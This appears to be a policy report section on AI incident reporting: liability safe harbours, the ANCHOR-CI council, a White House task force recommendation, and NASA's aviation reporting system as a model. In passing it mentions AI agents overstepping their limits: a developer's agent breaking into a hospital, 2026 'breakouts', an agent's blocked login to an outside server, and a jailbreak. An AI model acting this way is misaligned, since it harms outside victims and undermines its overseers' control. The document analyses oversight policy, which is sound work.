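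### CIPAC and ANCHOR-CI

Much useful information comes out in conversation, such as when an executive admits that a safeguard failed and someone from another company describes the same problem. For almost two decades, the main federal setting for such conversations was the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). DHS abolished it in March 2025 and presented its successor, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026.

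Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that CIPAC gave participants liability protections, so executives felt able to discuss incidents in a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure. The document establishing ANCHOR-CI omits those protections. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, the health sector's information-sharing centre, said the government must address the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

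ANCHOR-CI has a broader structure than its predecessor. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) lists four types of council: for single sectors, for problems that affect several sectors, for industries that do not fit the traditional sectors, and for regions. AI developers would fit most easily into the third type. DHS set up ANCHOR-CI for two years and can extend it.

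The loss may be smaller than it appears for purely technical discussions, since the 2015 Act covers indicators wherever companies exchange them. It is greater for discussions of strategy. For example, three developers and a power company might discuss whether to delay a model until the power company has repaired its equipment. The delay might be wise, but an agreement among competitors about when to release a product can raise antitrust concerns, and the Act's exemption does not cover it.

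The same concerns affect Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. FDD (2026) warned in July that companies would hesitate to disclose new vulnerabilities and details of how their models behave if disclosure raised liability or antitrust concerns. It urged Washington to build the legal framework before adversaries test the clearinghouse.

### The recommendation of 12 November

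On 12 November, officials from the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays this from Bloomberg, which relied on an unnamed official. The official said agencies may be using outdated standards to decide when to act against a company after an incident, which could discourage companies from sharing important information.

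It is unclear who would benefit from legal protection. Bloomberg says the aim is to get AI companies to report serious incidents. CNA's report describes options for encouraging operators of critical infrastructure to come forward. In *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, Geller writes about companies whose defences were overwhelmed by an AI-driven attack.

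The case for legal protection is strongest for victims. Defences that were reasonable for a hospital last year may not stop an attack by this year's models, and fining the hospital would not make the attackers weaker. This reasoning doesn't apply to a developer whose own agent broke into the hospital, because the developer chose the test, the permissions and the monitoring. A developer could argue for some protection on the separate ground that officials need information only it has, but it should have to provide that information in return.

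The government usually has five years to seek a civil penalty, so if agencies only postponed enforcement for 12 months, a company that reported an incident in December could still face a penalty for it two years later. Relief would protect companies much more if it permanently covered every incident reported during those 12 months.

Even then, federal agencies cannot waive other people's claims. A victim could still sue, a state attorney general could enforce state law, and the EU's AI Office could continue its investigation of OpenAI. By late November it was unclear whether any agency had adopted the recommendation.

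#### The FTC and the Justice Department

The recommendation was a clear change of tone. In mid-October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety, which raised the question of who would pay. That month the Force itself had threatened developers with unspecified consequences if they failed to report incidents.

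The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, was meanwhile investigating AI developers. *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* reported in September 2026 that an official had confirmed the industry-wide inquiry to Reuters. According to Shorouk News, the commission took steps toward legal action over product safety within days of the White House accord. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to the Force and attended the November meeting. He could make the recommendation more credible by saying publicly whether the FTC would use a voluntary incident report as evidence in its inquiry.

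The Justice Department has its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which it announced on 5 November. Under a memorandum of 13 October, the task force organises the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to the National Law Review. Its targets include foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. The task force is also the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force.

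The two policies do not necessarily conflict, because a government can prosecute fraud and still encourage honest reports of accidents. But a developer cannot tell in advance how prosecutors will classify its incident. The memorandum says prosecutors should notify the task force, if it asks, when they want to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges. The National Law Review expects this to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case. The task force will also write guidance on how to judge companies' compliance measures, which would be a good place to explain how much credit a company gets for reporting an incident before anyone else discovers it.

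### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. Since 1976, NASA has run the programme instead, as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It works as follows:

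1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA an account of something that went wrong.
2. NASA's analysts read it, call the reporter if they have questions, and then remove identifying details. The reporter gets a receipt.
3. NASA warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards and puts anonymised reports in a public database.
4. If the FAA learns of the same violation in another way, it can still find that the pilot broke the rules. It normally waives the penalty if the pilot reported to NASA within 10 days.

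The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities. The FAA also does not waive the penalty if the violation was deliberate, if it showed that the pilot was not competent, or if the pilot had committed another violation in the previous five years.

CAISI could play the role for AI that NASA plays in aviation safety reporting, because it has technical staff and cannot fine anyone. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market after receiving a report of a jailbreak. Developers may therefore prefer an organisation more independent of the government, such as a university institute.

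Reports would be harder to anonymize than in aviation, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers. A report on the Hugging Face attack would identify OpenAI even if analysts removed every name. The recipient could publish several reports together after a delay, with fewer details, but other developers need some of those details quickly, so a private exchange among developers would have to supplement the public database.

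NASA's system protects individuals, whereas the main worry about AI is what companies disclose. The FAA's separate programme for companies is a closer model. An airline can usually avoid a civil penalty if it discloses an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation immediately and makes a lasting fix. An AI scheme could protect both companies and individuals, so that an engineer could report a problem that managers preferred not to disclose.

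Aviation's distinction between near-misses and accidents also suggests which AI incidents belong in a confidential reporting system. An agent's blocked attempt to log in to an outside server is a near-miss and could go into that system. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal affected an outsider, so it should count as an accident, with an ordinary investigation and notice to the victim.

### Protecting the report but not the conduct

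A safe harbour is a legal promise not to hold a report against the company that made it. Supporters argue that without one, officials will learn little. Under the present rules, a company that reports a problem can end up worse off than a competitor that hides the same problem. Near-misses are the clearest example, because they leave no victim who might reveal them.

Opponents of legal protection can point to the breakouts of 2026. According to CNA, companies disclosed some of them only after independent researchers had found them. Such companies may respond better to penalties than to legal protection. Broad immunity could also reward carelessness. If reporting a flaw removed all liability for it, a developer could report every weakness it knew about, repair none of them, and leave victims such as hospitals to pay for the damage.

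This objection is persuasive against immunity for the incident but much less so against protection for the report. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 separates the two. If a company tells DHS in good faith about weak points in critical infrastructure, nobody may use that submission directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent, but anyone who obtains the same information independently may use it. The water company in the pump controller case might use this law to report that it cannot replace its forty controllers before spring. If the town's water later made people ill, those people could still demand the maintenance records in court.

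A similar law for AI incidents could attach conditions:

- The developer must notify the organisations its agent affected no later than it reports to the government.
- It must preserve the logs and the weights. Courts and investigators can obtain them in the usual way.
- Nobody can use the report, or the developer's later discussions with officials about it, as evidence of fault.
- The developer loses this protection if it lied, left out important facts or had ignored an earlier warning about the same failure.
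- The government publishes an anonymised summary within a fixed time, so that the public learns what happened even if it does not learn who was responsible.

Under this design, victims could not use the developer's frank report in court, though it would be easier to understand than a million lines of logs. In return, they would get earlier notice, which is usually more valuable while an intruder's access tokens still work. Congress could also require the developer to give each victim a factual timeline that the victim may use in court.

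Protecting the report may still not be enough. Suppose it reduces the cost of reporting in the earlier example from $20 million to $12 million, because plaintiffs have to assemble the evidence themselves. Silence still costs only $5 million on average. A fine of more than $70 million for concealment would make reporting cheaper than silence, since 0.1 × ($50 million + $70 million) is $12 million. Raising the chance of discovery from 10 to 25 per cent would do the same without any fine, because the expected cost of silence would rise to $12.5 million.

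External auditors could find incidents that a developer left out of its reports by comparing those reports with a sample of the agents' logs. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire such auditors by the end of 2026, and their oversight committees are to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* Plaintiffs will also be interested in the auditors' findings, so companies and auditors need to agree before the first audit who may see them and what the auditor must do if the board decides not to disclose them.
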